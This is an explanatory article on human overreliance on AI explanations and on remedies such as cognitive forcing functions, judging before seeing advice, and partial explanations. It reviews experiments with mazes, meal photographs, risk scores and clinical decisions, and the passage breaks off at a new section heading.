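# Cognitive forcing and mandatory rival hypotheses as remedies for overreliance on explanations

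## Overreliance on explanations and why it happens

AI systems often give a reason along with an answer, such as a highlighted patch of a photograph, a paragraph of justification, or a ranking of the inputs that counted most. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer or explanation when it is wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction have repeatedly found overreliance, both with and without explanations. The remedies they have tried include cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people reason before they can accept an answer, and asking people for a rival hypothesis, a different cause that would also account for the observations. How well these remedies should work depends on why people overrely, and researchers disagree about that.

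Suppose an engineer maintains an image model that sorts parcels into damaged and undamaged, and after some months the model starts to flag sound parcels as damaged. The engineer runs an interpretability tool on the failures. The tool's heat maps are brightest over the shipping labels, and its one-line summary is that the model responds to creased labels. This explanation is plausible, since many of the parcels do have creased labels, so the engineer collects more photographs of creased labels, retrains the model and releases it. The failures continue because the real cause is a new camera at one depot that takes darker pictures. An intervention test, which changes an input or an internal part of a model to see whether its behaviour changes, would have exposed the mistake in minutes. The engineer could have brightened a few of the photographs and run the model again, but already had an answer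 and saw no reason to look for another.

### Planting errors and counting acceptances

Overreliance of this kind is hard to count in real-world use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to label 1,339 records from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm involving AI, and identify those in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking. This count covers only reported failures. It leaves out the wrong answers that people caught and the right answers that they rejected, so it can't give a rate of overreliance.

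Experimenters measure overreliance by planting the AI's errors themselves. They choose cases with an established answer, decide in advance how often the AI will be wrong, and record what participants do on each case. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people look for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI, which pointed to the wrong exit on six of thirty mazes. Overreliance is the share of those six wrong suggestions that a participant accepts, so someone who accepts four scores 67%, regardless of their answers on the other twenty-four mazes. Each maze had four possible exits because a person who guesses at random on a yes-or-no question agrees with a wrong AI half the time, which makes real overreliance hard to see. With four exits, random guesses match the wrong suggestion only 25% of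 the time.

Underreliance is the opposite error, which experimenters measure in cases where the AI is right but the person rejects its answer or explanation. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance.

The two counts have to stay separate, because overall accuracy can rise while people get no better at spotting errors. Write *r* for the share of cases on which the AI is right, *a* for the share of its right answers that people accept, and *b* for the share of its wrong answers that they accept. On a yes-or-no question,

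accuracy = *r·a* + (1 − *r*)·(1 − *b*).

If people agree with the AI more often whether or not it is right, so that *a* and *b* both rise by *d*, accuracy changes by (2*r* − 1)·*d*. When the AI is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by half the increase in agreement. When it is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change, and when it is right less often than that, accuracy falls.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 German-speaking adults, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. When the advice came with a written explanation, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change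 too small to tell from noise with only four wrong answers per person. Since 75% of the advice was right, these changes should raise accuracy by about three points, which they did. The improvement was significant in the preregistered test (p = .025, one-sided), but Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Underreliance was also the more common error in that experiment. Participants rejected correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and accepted wrong advice on about 15%. The four groups scored between 61.8% and 66.9%, while a participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%.

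### What happens when people see a reason

Explanations mostly don't help people catch an AI's wrong answers. The hope is that a wrong answer will come with a bad reason, which readers will notice. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's decisions and explanations added nothing further.

Some of the clearest evidence of overreliance comes from images. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of 50 crowd workers each, who on average rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. In one task, each worker saw a photograph of a bird with a visual explanation of an image model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names, so workers had to go by the explanation. With GradCAM, which lays a heat map over the regions of an image that contributed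 most to a prediction, workers believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. They told right from wrong somewhat better with two of the other three methods, and slightly worse with the third, believing 66.0% of the right predictions and 62.8% of the wrong ones. Even with the best of the four, which matches patches of the photograph to patches from the model's training images, workers believed 53.6% of the wrong predictions.

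Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their design supports only the narrower claim that people leaned towards belief either way. The study had no group without explanations, because with the names hidden such a group would have had no basis for judging. The figures therefore can't show that explanations raised belief.

A harder version of the task is more informative for anyone who investigates failures. Workers saw four candidate predictions side by side, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the right one. Workers with GradCAM maps of birds chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's own prediction was right, but 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The second figure is the relevant one for engineers who open an interpretability tool after a failure, because they are always examining a case the model got wrong.

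Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users*, set a task still closer to the engineer's job. They showed 150 crowd workers photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct labels, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some also saw five heat maps, produced by three different methods, of where the classifier had "looked". Workers guessed less accurately with the maps, which should have helped them if they conveyed anything useful about how the classifier worked. In the first experiment, in which many workers served in both groups, accuracy was 0.81 without the maps and 0.73 with them. In the second, which used the same 200 images for both groups and kept the workers separate, accuracy was 0.73 without the maps and 0.63 with them. Shen and Huang summarize this as a drop of roughly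 10%.

Heat maps lowered workers' accuracy on two kinds of classifier error. Where the classifier had confused two things that look alike, accuracy in the second experiment was 0.84 without maps and 0.66 with them. Where it had relied on the background (reporting a shower curtain in a bathroom that has none), accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.41, though on only 18 images. Where it had relied on one part of an object, or on the wrong object among several, the maps may have helped slightly, but the gains were not statistically significant. The four false options were drawn at random from a thousand labels, so a worker without maps could often succeed by picking the label that most resembled the picture. This would inflate the scores without maps, but it would not show that the maps were useful. The drop on background errors is a concern for the method because people hope heat maps will reveal that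 kind of mistake.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026) reports more encouraging results. The experiment gave 208 crowd workers eight claims to fact-check, along with a language model's verdict on each, its stated certainty, and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation that justified the verdict, a second read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty score. Workers then chose either to use the AI's prediction or to "do more research". The type of explanation made no detectable difference to how often they chose each option. The table compares these rates with those from the car and bird experiments.

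| Task | What people saw with the answer | Accepted when AI right | Accepted when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs (50 crowd workers per method) | GradCAM heat map | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Used-car prices (240 adults) | No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Used-car prices | Written explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Fact-checking (208 crowd workers) | Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
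| Fact-checking | Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Fact-checking | Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The fact-checkers accepted far fewer wrong answers than the others, surely in part because they could ask for more research, which is easier than declaring the AI mistaken. The evidence probably mattered too. In earlier studies with links to outside sources, only 10 to 28% of people clicked, whereas 64% of participants here opened both documents for every claim. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. So the explanations did not make these people measurably more gullible, but they did replace some reading. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but a gap of four points, like the one between 35.5% and 39.5%, could easily be real and go undetected.

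### Quick judgement or a reckoning of costs

The older explanation for overreliance comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It divides reasoning into System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. People mostly use System 1, which is fast because it relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. On this account, people apply such a rule to explanations: they take the fact that an AI has offered a reason as a sign of competence and move on without weighing the reason. The AI's answer also acts as an anchor, so any later thinking starts from it and stays close to it.

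Kim and colleagues asked their workers how much more accurate an unexplained model would have to be before they would prefer it to one with explanations. The average answer ranged from 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses to 10.9 for high-risk ones, even though the workers had just done rather badly with the explanations. In the used-car experiment, some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This extra detail raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. The effect came from listings where the two partial assessments agreed. Participants took agreement as confirmation, but it did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments matched. In the fact-checking study, people who trusted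 the system more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the evidence, though both correlations were small (0.26 and −0.29).

Vasconcelos and colleagues think this picture makes overreliance look more inevitable than it is. People read an email program's suggested reply before sending it to their boss, for example. In their cost-benefit account, a person weighs the effort of checking, and the value of a correct answer, against the ease of agreeing. Checking can mean doing the task alone or verifying the AI's explanation, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. In most earlier experiments it hadn't. Lead author Helena Vasconcelos gave an example in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In a reading-comprehension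 task, participants could check the AI by reading the passage or by working through its explanation, but the two took about the same effort, so they did neither.

The maze experiments tested this with 731 crowd workers over five studies. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, and some participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route ran through a wall. The highlighting made no difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the large ones, where following a coloured line was much easier than solving the maze alone. The researchers then gave a new group the same routes as text ("left, left, up, right, down"), which is tedious to trace, and these people overrelied as much as those with no explanation.

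The researchers also made the error obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw that version. People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. In the last study, participants repeatedly chose between doing mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing them with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer moved up or down after each choice until participants had no preference between the two options. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

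The researchers expected the highlighting to reduce overreliance in the medium mazes as well as the large ones, but found no clear reduction in the medium mazes. They also expected its benefit in the large mazes to depend on a person's Need for Cognition, a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They found no sign of this, and suggest that mazes of that size may be too hard even for people who like hard puzzles.

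These experiments have limits that matter for the parcel engineer. Every wrong explanation in the mazes contained a visible error, a line through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their explanations "perfect" and say that real systems do not provide them. A heat map over a creased label has no comparable sign of error. Nothing in the map distinguishes a model that responds to creases from one that responds to dim light and happens to have its strongest activity over the label, so reading the map carefully takes little effort but is not enough to check it. The participants were also crowd workers playing a low-stakes game, and some said they enjoyed it.

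The two accounts overlap, since people who find thinking effortful will do less of it, but they suggest different remedies. If the mere presence of a reason triggers a quick judgement, people will accept a clearer explanation just as quickly, and perhaps more so. An interruption that engages System 2 should help, ideally before the AI's answer can anchor their judgement. If people are instead weighing effort against reward, a designer can make errors easier to see, raise the reward for being right, or make agreement more troublesome. Vasconcelos et al. put forcing functions in the last group. A forcing function that makes agreement more troublesome without making checking easier should drive some people to ignore the AI altogether, including when it is right. Vasconcelos et al. note that in Buçinca et al.'s 2021 experiment with forcing functions, people did accept fewer right answers as well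 as fewer wrong ones.

Neither account explains all the results. The cost-benefit account largely fits the fact-checkers, who could open documents with one click but opened fewer when they had a summary. Shen and Huang's result is harder to explain this way. People who found the heat maps too much trouble could have ignored them, and would then have scored the same as people without them. But the group given heat maps scored lower, so the maps must have led some of them to wrong answers they would not have chosen unaided, which looks more like anchoring than saving effort.

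### Forcing functions in medicine

Cognitive forcing is older than the research on AI advice. Pat Croskerry, who works on medical education, described it for emergency physicians in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in the emergency department, and that they are costly but highly preventable. Clinicians who practise metacognition, or monitoring their own reasoning, can develop strategies that stop these errors before they take effect. Some strategies are universal, some apply to a general type of situation, and some guard against a known trap with a particular disease.

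A diagnostic time-out is one example of such a strategy. The medical review *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* describes a patient on asthma treatment who isn't getting better. The natural next step is to add another drug, but in a time-out the clinician asks whether the patient has asthma at all. The trigger is the absence of the expected response, which the clinician can recognise without suspecting any bias. Guidance for asthma in primary care uses about four weeks of anti-inflammatory treatment as one benchmark. The parcel engineer could have used the same rule, reopening the diagnosis if the failures continued after the fix, before collecting more photographs of labels.

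Differential diagnosis checklists, which list the conditions that could produce a given complaint, are also meant to keep clinicians from settling on an explanation too early. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* explains that the hypotheses physicians have in mind determine what information they look for and how they interpret it, and that physicians tend to miss a diagnosis they have not considered even when they encounter evidence for it. If the engineer's list had included "the camera changed", the engineer might have seen the dark photographs as a clue.

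Training people about bias is a different kind of remedy. In a typical session, a lecturer explains dual-process theory, names the common biases and describes situations in which they tend to occur. Weeks later, in the middle of a shift, the doctor has to notice the right moment and apply the lesson alone. *Delayed diagnosis* calls awareness alone "a weak intervention" because these biases operate precisely when the clinician believes the diagnosis is settled. Croskerry (2013), in a review of ways to reduce bias, similarly observes that many obstacles to changing how people think are themselves biases.

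Trials of training to counter cognitive errors have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. Emergency residents who were taught forcing strategies after a simulation full of traps reported knowing more about such strategies, but this doesn't show that they made fewer errors. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, considers the research mixed but tending to favour training.

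The most awkward result for cognitive forcing in that review comes from Sherbino's study, in which medical students trained to use forcing strategies made as many diagnostic errors on computer-based cases as before. A mnemonic checklist did improve other students' decisions on case scenarios. Sherbino's students, however, had to remember to use the strategies themselves, so the intervention was closer to training than to a required step in the procedure. Researchers in medical education also disagree about how much System 2 corrects errors. Some reject the view that slow thinking checks the errors of fast thinking, and if they are right, telling clinicians to slow down will not reliably fix their diagnoses.

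Software can remove the need for people to remember to use the strategy. A program can hide the AI's answer until the user has entered their own, and in 2021 Buçinca and colleagues adapted the medical idea to software of this kind.

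## Judging first, waiting, or asking for the AI's answer

The simplest forcing functions don't alter the AI's answer or explanation, only when people see them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their decision. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the answer, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

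### What holding back the answer is meant to do

Judging first is a remedy for anchoring because people who have already recorded their own answer can compare it with the AI's. If the two differ, the case is worth a second look. Buçinca and colleagues expected participants to be curious about why the AI had chosen differently.

How much this can help depends on what people would have answered alone. Take only the cases that the AI gets wrong. Let *h* be the share of them that people get right unaided, and *s* the share of those right answers that people give up after seeing the AI's. Leaving aside anyone who starts wrong and ends right,

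accuracy when the AI is wrong = *h*·(1 − *s*).

Judging first is supposed to keep *s* low, but it does not improve *h*. Suppose the parcel engineer writes down "the photographs from one depot look dark" before opening the heat maps. The tool's summary about creased labels then conflicts with the note, which gives the engineer a reason to test both ideas. If the engineer instead writes "probably the labels", the heat maps match that guess, and the engineer becomes more confident in the wrong cause.

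Waiting works less directly. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that participants would form their own guess while the screen showed the message "AI is processing the image", then check the AI's explanation against it. The design doesn't require this, and a participant can spend the 30 seconds looking at something else. The idea came partly from a 2019 paper by Park and colleagues, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, which Buçinca and colleagues cite as evidence that slowness makes users more accurate. The title describes a narrower effect, which is that users better judge how accurate the algorithm is. Someone can learn that an algorithm is right three times out of four and still not know which of its answers are wrong.

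Showing the answer on request has a different rationale. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts what they already think. People who ask for the advice should resist it less, and may read the explanation more carefully because they chose to see it. Less resistance would reduce underreliance, since people can resist good advice too. The researchers considered showing the answer on request a light form of forcing. A person who clicks the button immediately on every question sees the ordinary display after one extra click.

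### The meal-substitution experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not report, leaving 199. Participants spent about 15 minutes on the study and earned $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch.

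Participants saw a photograph of a meal in which one ingredient had far more carbohydrate than the others. They had to pick that ingredient from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right on 75% of the questions. It listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised in the photograph and suggested four substitutes for the one highest in carbohydrate, each with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and a flavour similarity. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate. On a plate of rice, chicken and beans, for example, it might leave out the rice and recommend replacing something that had little carbohydrate. Anyone could see these errors by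 comparing the AI's list with the photograph, just as anyone could see the routes that ran through walls in the maze experiments.

Two plain designs served as comparisons. One showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and the other added a statement of the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Another condition had no AI. Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different randomly chosen design in each block. The first question of each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the remaining twelve.

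| Result | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's complete wrong answer accepted | n/a | 30% | 26% |

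Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance when participants chose which ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, they accepted its choice 48% of the time with forcing and 64% with plain explanations (p = .003). They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% with plain explanations. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by 22 points with forcing and 41 with plain explanations.

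The recovery looks small given that one of the three designs made people answer before they saw anything from the AI. Buçinca and colleagues' tables combine the three designs, so the figures for judging first alone could differ somewhat. If those participants were initially as accurate as the no-AI group (*h* = 0.49) and finished at the combined figure of 27%, then *s* was about 0.45. Nearly half of the people who had the right ingredient would have dropped it for the AI's wrong one, even though the photograph in front of them showed the mistake.

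Forcing did not improve overall performance, contrary to one of the researchers' hypotheses. The 19-point gain on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong should have raised the overall score for ingredient choice by almost five points, but that score rose by one point, which was well within the noise. The rounded figures imply that people with forcing did roughly five points worse than the plain-explanation group on the questions the AI got right. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, and neither group came close to that.

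For the complete two-part decision, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% with forcing was not statistically significant, although people got both choices right more often (9% against 3%). The ingredient measure is the better guide here because the two-part measure misses much of the overreliance in this experiment. The planted error was always in the ingredient to remove, and someone who accepted it but chose a different substitute from the AI's top choice was counted as having made an independent mistake. In the plain-explanation group, 64% of decisions followed the AI on the wrong ingredient but only 30% followed it on both choices, so the two-part measure did not count more than half of the decisions that accepted the planted error as overreliance.

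The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, but this doesn't show that they work equally well. The analysis of the AI's wrong answers used 663 decisions across five designs. That is about 130 per design, from some 44 people who each saw three wrong answers. A sample of that size could easily be too small to detect a moderate advantage for judging first over a 30-second wait. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the benefits went mainly to people with a high Need for Cognition.

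The experiment's forcing designs made participants decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or click to see it. None of the six conditions required anyone to criticise the AI's answer or suggest another. The paper's introduction does mention asking a person "to explicitly rule out an alternative", but as an example of a forcing function from other fields. The researchers also ran three exploratory designs that they do not describe. The reported results are evidence about interruptions, and they can't be used to support compulsory questions or rival hypotheses.

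Many studies test explanations with a proxy task, such as predicting an AI's output from its explanation, so participants have to study the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues regard this as a strong form of forcing, and they expect proxy tasks to make explanations look better than tasks in which people make their own decisions. Shen and Huang used a proxy task in which workers guessed a classifier's wrong label with the help of heat maps, but the heat maps lowered accuracy.

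### Judging before seeing a risk score

Two years earlier, Green and Chen had tested judging first with a different kind of advice, risk scores, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. A risk score is a predicted probability, such as a 40% chance that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. Courts use such scores, and a judge can depart from one by any amount instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

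The idea of asking people to judge first came partly from watching what they already did. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 crowd workers predict defendants' risk and showed each worker the risk score either immediately or not at all. Workers who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Many people in that experiment had made their own prediction before considering the score. Some also did this unprompted in the later experiment, and one wrote, "I tried not to look at it until I came to my own conclusion".

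The later experiment ran in March 2019 with crowd workers, 1,156 of them predicting what defendants would do and 732 predicting whether borrowers would default on loans. Each saw 40 short profiles and gave a probability for each in steps of 10%. Workers in the judgment-first condition predicted from the profile, then saw the score for the same person and predicted again. Green and Chen marked every prediction with

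score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 20% for someone who repaid the loan earns 0.96, and a prediction of 50% always earns 0.75. This is why the averages below sit so close together.

| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Risk score shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judged first: before seeing the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
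| Judged first: after seeing the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who judged first gave the most accurate final predictions in both settings. Their advantage over people who saw the score right away was statistically significant (p = .041 for defendants and p = .019 for loans) but tiny, at 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations. Green and Chen estimate that making the risk model about 1% more accurate, without changing the display, would have produced the same improvement.

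Most of that improvement appeared before participants in the judgment-first condition saw the score for the case in hand, so it did not come from resisting an anchor. Their first predictions were already better than the no-score group's, though both groups had the same information about the case at that point. Those first predictions accounted for about 70% of their final gain over the no-score group on defendants and 75% on loans. Green and Chen attribute this to training, because participants saw the model's score after each prediction and learned from it. First predictions improved sharply after a single case in the loan task and gradually over the 40 cases in the defendant task. An engineer investigating one failure of one model has no run of similar cases to learn from, so this part of the benefit would be hard to reproduce.

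Judging first also did not help people tell good scores from bad ones. Green and Chen measured how far each prediction moved towards the score:

influence = (final prediction − starting prediction) / (risk score − starting prediction).

If someone starts at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 40%, the score's influence is 0.5. If people were checking the score against the profile, influence should have been higher on the cases where the score was more accurate. In the judgment-first condition, it was not higher on those cases in either setting. Each participant saw a different set of 40 cases, so the model did better for some than for others, and those for whom it did better rated it as *less* accurate.

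Judging first had a much larger effect on the racial gap in the score's influence. When people saw the score at once and it was higher than they would have guessed alone, its influence on their predictions was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. When they judged first, the gap was 0.07. Part of this drop may come from the measurement, because Green and Chen measured influence against each person's own first prediction in the judgment-first condition and against the no-score group's average in the other conditions. A second measure without this problem also showed a drop. People who saw the score at once deviated from it in a direction that was harsher on Black defendants than on white ones, by 2.3 percentage points of predicted risk, and judging first reduced this to 0.6.

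Green and Chen stress that their participants were lay people acting as judges and lenders. Their experiment also can't give a rate of overreliance, because no single probability estimate is simply wrong. It does suggest that committing to a judgment early could protect people from absorbing a bias. Later work tested this more directly.

### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health crises. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias by race or religion. With recommendations from a biased algorithm, clinicians and non-experts alike chose the police more often when the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man.

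Judging first ought to work here. People's unaided decisions were sound, so *h* was high, and the forcing function only had to stop people from giving those decisions up. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a 2023 study of decision support in depression care, described delays and initial decisions without AI as promising ways to reduce overreliance, but said nobody had yet explored their effect on psychiatric decisions.

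In an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), 373 participants judged the risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) report that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants with a low Need for Cognition.

The failure is hard to reconcile with Green and Chen's smaller racial gaps, but easier to reconcile with the meal experiment. A missing ingredient is visible in the photograph, so a person who stops to look can find it. A biased recommendation usually looks reasonable in any single case, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many cases, so thinking longer about one emergency is unlikely to reveal it. On this reading, forcing works when people are able to recognise the error but haven't used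 that ability. The emergency and meal experiments used different tasks and measured different outcomes (bias in one, wrong answers in the other), so comparing them can't show whether this reading is right.

Changing the form of the advice did work in the earlier emergency experiment. When the biased algorithm gave a descriptive flag instead of recommending an action, both clinicians and non-experts kept to their original, unbiased decisions. Both groups saw the flag immediately, without having to decide first. If people will follow whatever an AI tells them to do, removing its recommendation may be more effective than delaying it.

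Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that people give language models in decisions, refers to work in which forcing functions made people defer to automation more. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who stop heeding warnings that interrupt them too often. Requiring a first answer may fail in a similar way, because someone who has to enter one forty times a day will soon learn to do it quickly, and a careless first answer doesn't protect them from anchoring on the AI's.

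### Professionals who already have a view

Buçinca and colleagues chose meals because expert participants are expensive and hard to recruit. They have "some confidence" that their results will generalise, arguing that experts also reason by rules of thumb and have the same biases. This is a reason to expect experts to overrely too. It is weaker evidence about how they will behave once they have committed to an answer, because a psychologist's first judgment about a patient is a professional opinion, unlike a crowd worker's guess about the carbohydrate in a photograph.

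Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied how psychologists respond to AI recommendations about triage (sorting patients by need). The psychologists trusted and accepted a recommendation more when it matched their own judgment, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from it. Bashkirova and Krpan think practitioners could therefore correct some faulty AI advice, but doubt that an unbiased AI would do much to correct the practitioners.

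Professionals who write down an answer before seeing the AI's will probably hold on to it better than the meal participants did. That helps when the AI is wrong, but it leads to underreliance when the AI is right and the professional isn't. When both make the same mistake, the professional takes the agreement as confirmation and has even less reason to look further. If a doctor and a model both wrongly diagnose asthma in a wheezing patient, for example, the error can go unnoticed for months. Asking the doctor to answer first doesn't prompt them to consider another diagnosis.

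## Partial explanations and compulsory questions

Forcing functions that only change when an AI's answer appears still let people skim the explanation. Other designs ask people to work on the explanation itself. A partial explanation leaves out a piece for the reader to supply, and a compulsory question must be answered before the reader can continue. Both can fail, because readers can ignore the missing piece or enter any answer to get past the question.

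### Explanations with a gap

Suppose an AI recommends a route between two towns on a map that marks the length of every road. A full explanation might give the running total at each junction, while a partial one might stop halfway and leave the reader to finish the sum. Readers who finish it have their own total to compare with other routes. But readers can also skip the sum, because they already have the recommended route.

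*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on partial explanations, with participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by numbered lines, where the shortest path is the one with the lowest total. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short passages. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance significantly compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high Need for Cognition benefited more from the explanations.

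A partial explanation differs from no explanation both in giving some information and in leaving a gap, so only the comparison with full explanations bears on cognitive forcing. If the gap were what helped people, partial explanations should have done better than full ones, which give more information and leave no gap. They did worse, so the simplest reading is that the part people could see protected them and the missing part left them worse off.

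Not all later papers report this result in full. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that partial explanations and similar designs have reduced overreliance, without mentioning that full explanations did better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report both comparisons. A designer who read only the first account might cut explanations down to protect people from overreliance.

The ranking fits the cost-benefit account of overreliance. Anyone can check a path by adding up numbers, or a spelling correction by looking at the word, so a complete explanation makes checking easy, as the highlighted routes did in the large mazes. The parcel engineer's heat maps contained no visible error, so showing only half of each would have left less to look at and still given no hint of the camera.

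### Leaving out the answer

A designer can also keep the reasoning and leave out the answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared a design of this kind with two other interventions for people taking advice from a language model. Their 400 online participants each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of beans in two glass jars from photographs. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged, and each of the other three saw it with one of the interventions.

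| Intervention | What the participant saw | Does it force thought? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance disclaimer | The advice with a fixed note urging the reader to verify it | No | Better appropriate reliance, on the LSAT questions only |
| Uncertainty highlighting | The advice with the model's least certain words marked | No | Least effect on reliance; worse impressions among participants |
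| Implicit answer | Guidance from which the reader had to work out the recommended answer | Yes | Better self-reliance on both tasks; significantly more time |

Appropriate reliance here means following the AI when it is right and oneself when it is wrong, and self-reliance is the second of these. Bo and colleagues describe all three interventions as ways to engage people's thinking, but only the implicit answer meets the definition of a cognitive forcing function, because a person can accept the advice without reading the disclaimer or looking at the highlights. All four groups, including the one given ordinary advice, also had to answer first, which is another forcing function. The researchers added this step so that paid participants would engage with the problem like a student who tries it before asking a chatbot. The results therefore measure what each intervention adds to judging first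 but can't show how it would work alone.

The interventions reduced overreliance, but in most cases they also reduced the use of good advice. If both drop equally, accuracy falls whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Only the disclaimer, which didn't require people to do anything, made them better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, and that result rests on two LSAT questions. Participants' confidence also generally rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one, which is a bad sign for remedies that depend on people noticing their own doubts.

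*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested what happens when an AI gives an explanation but no recommendation. In three experiments, people made decisions about nutrition with a simulated AI. Those who saw both a recommendation and an explanation made better choices but learned nothing about nutrition, and the same happened when people chose first and saw the AI's advice afterwards. Those who saw only the explanation, and had to reach the decision themselves, made better choices and also learned. This learning suggests that they processed the explanation, because people are unlikely to remember facts from an explanation they didn't process.

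This is still only indirect evidence about overreliance. People who see no recommendation can't accept a wrong one, but they can still accept a wrong explanation and draw the wrong conclusion from it. An engineer who sees heat maps without the one-line summary about creased labels will probably come up with that summary unaided, since the maps are brightest over the labels. Evaluative AI tries to address this by showing evidence for and against each option and recommending none.

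### Questions about an AI's plan

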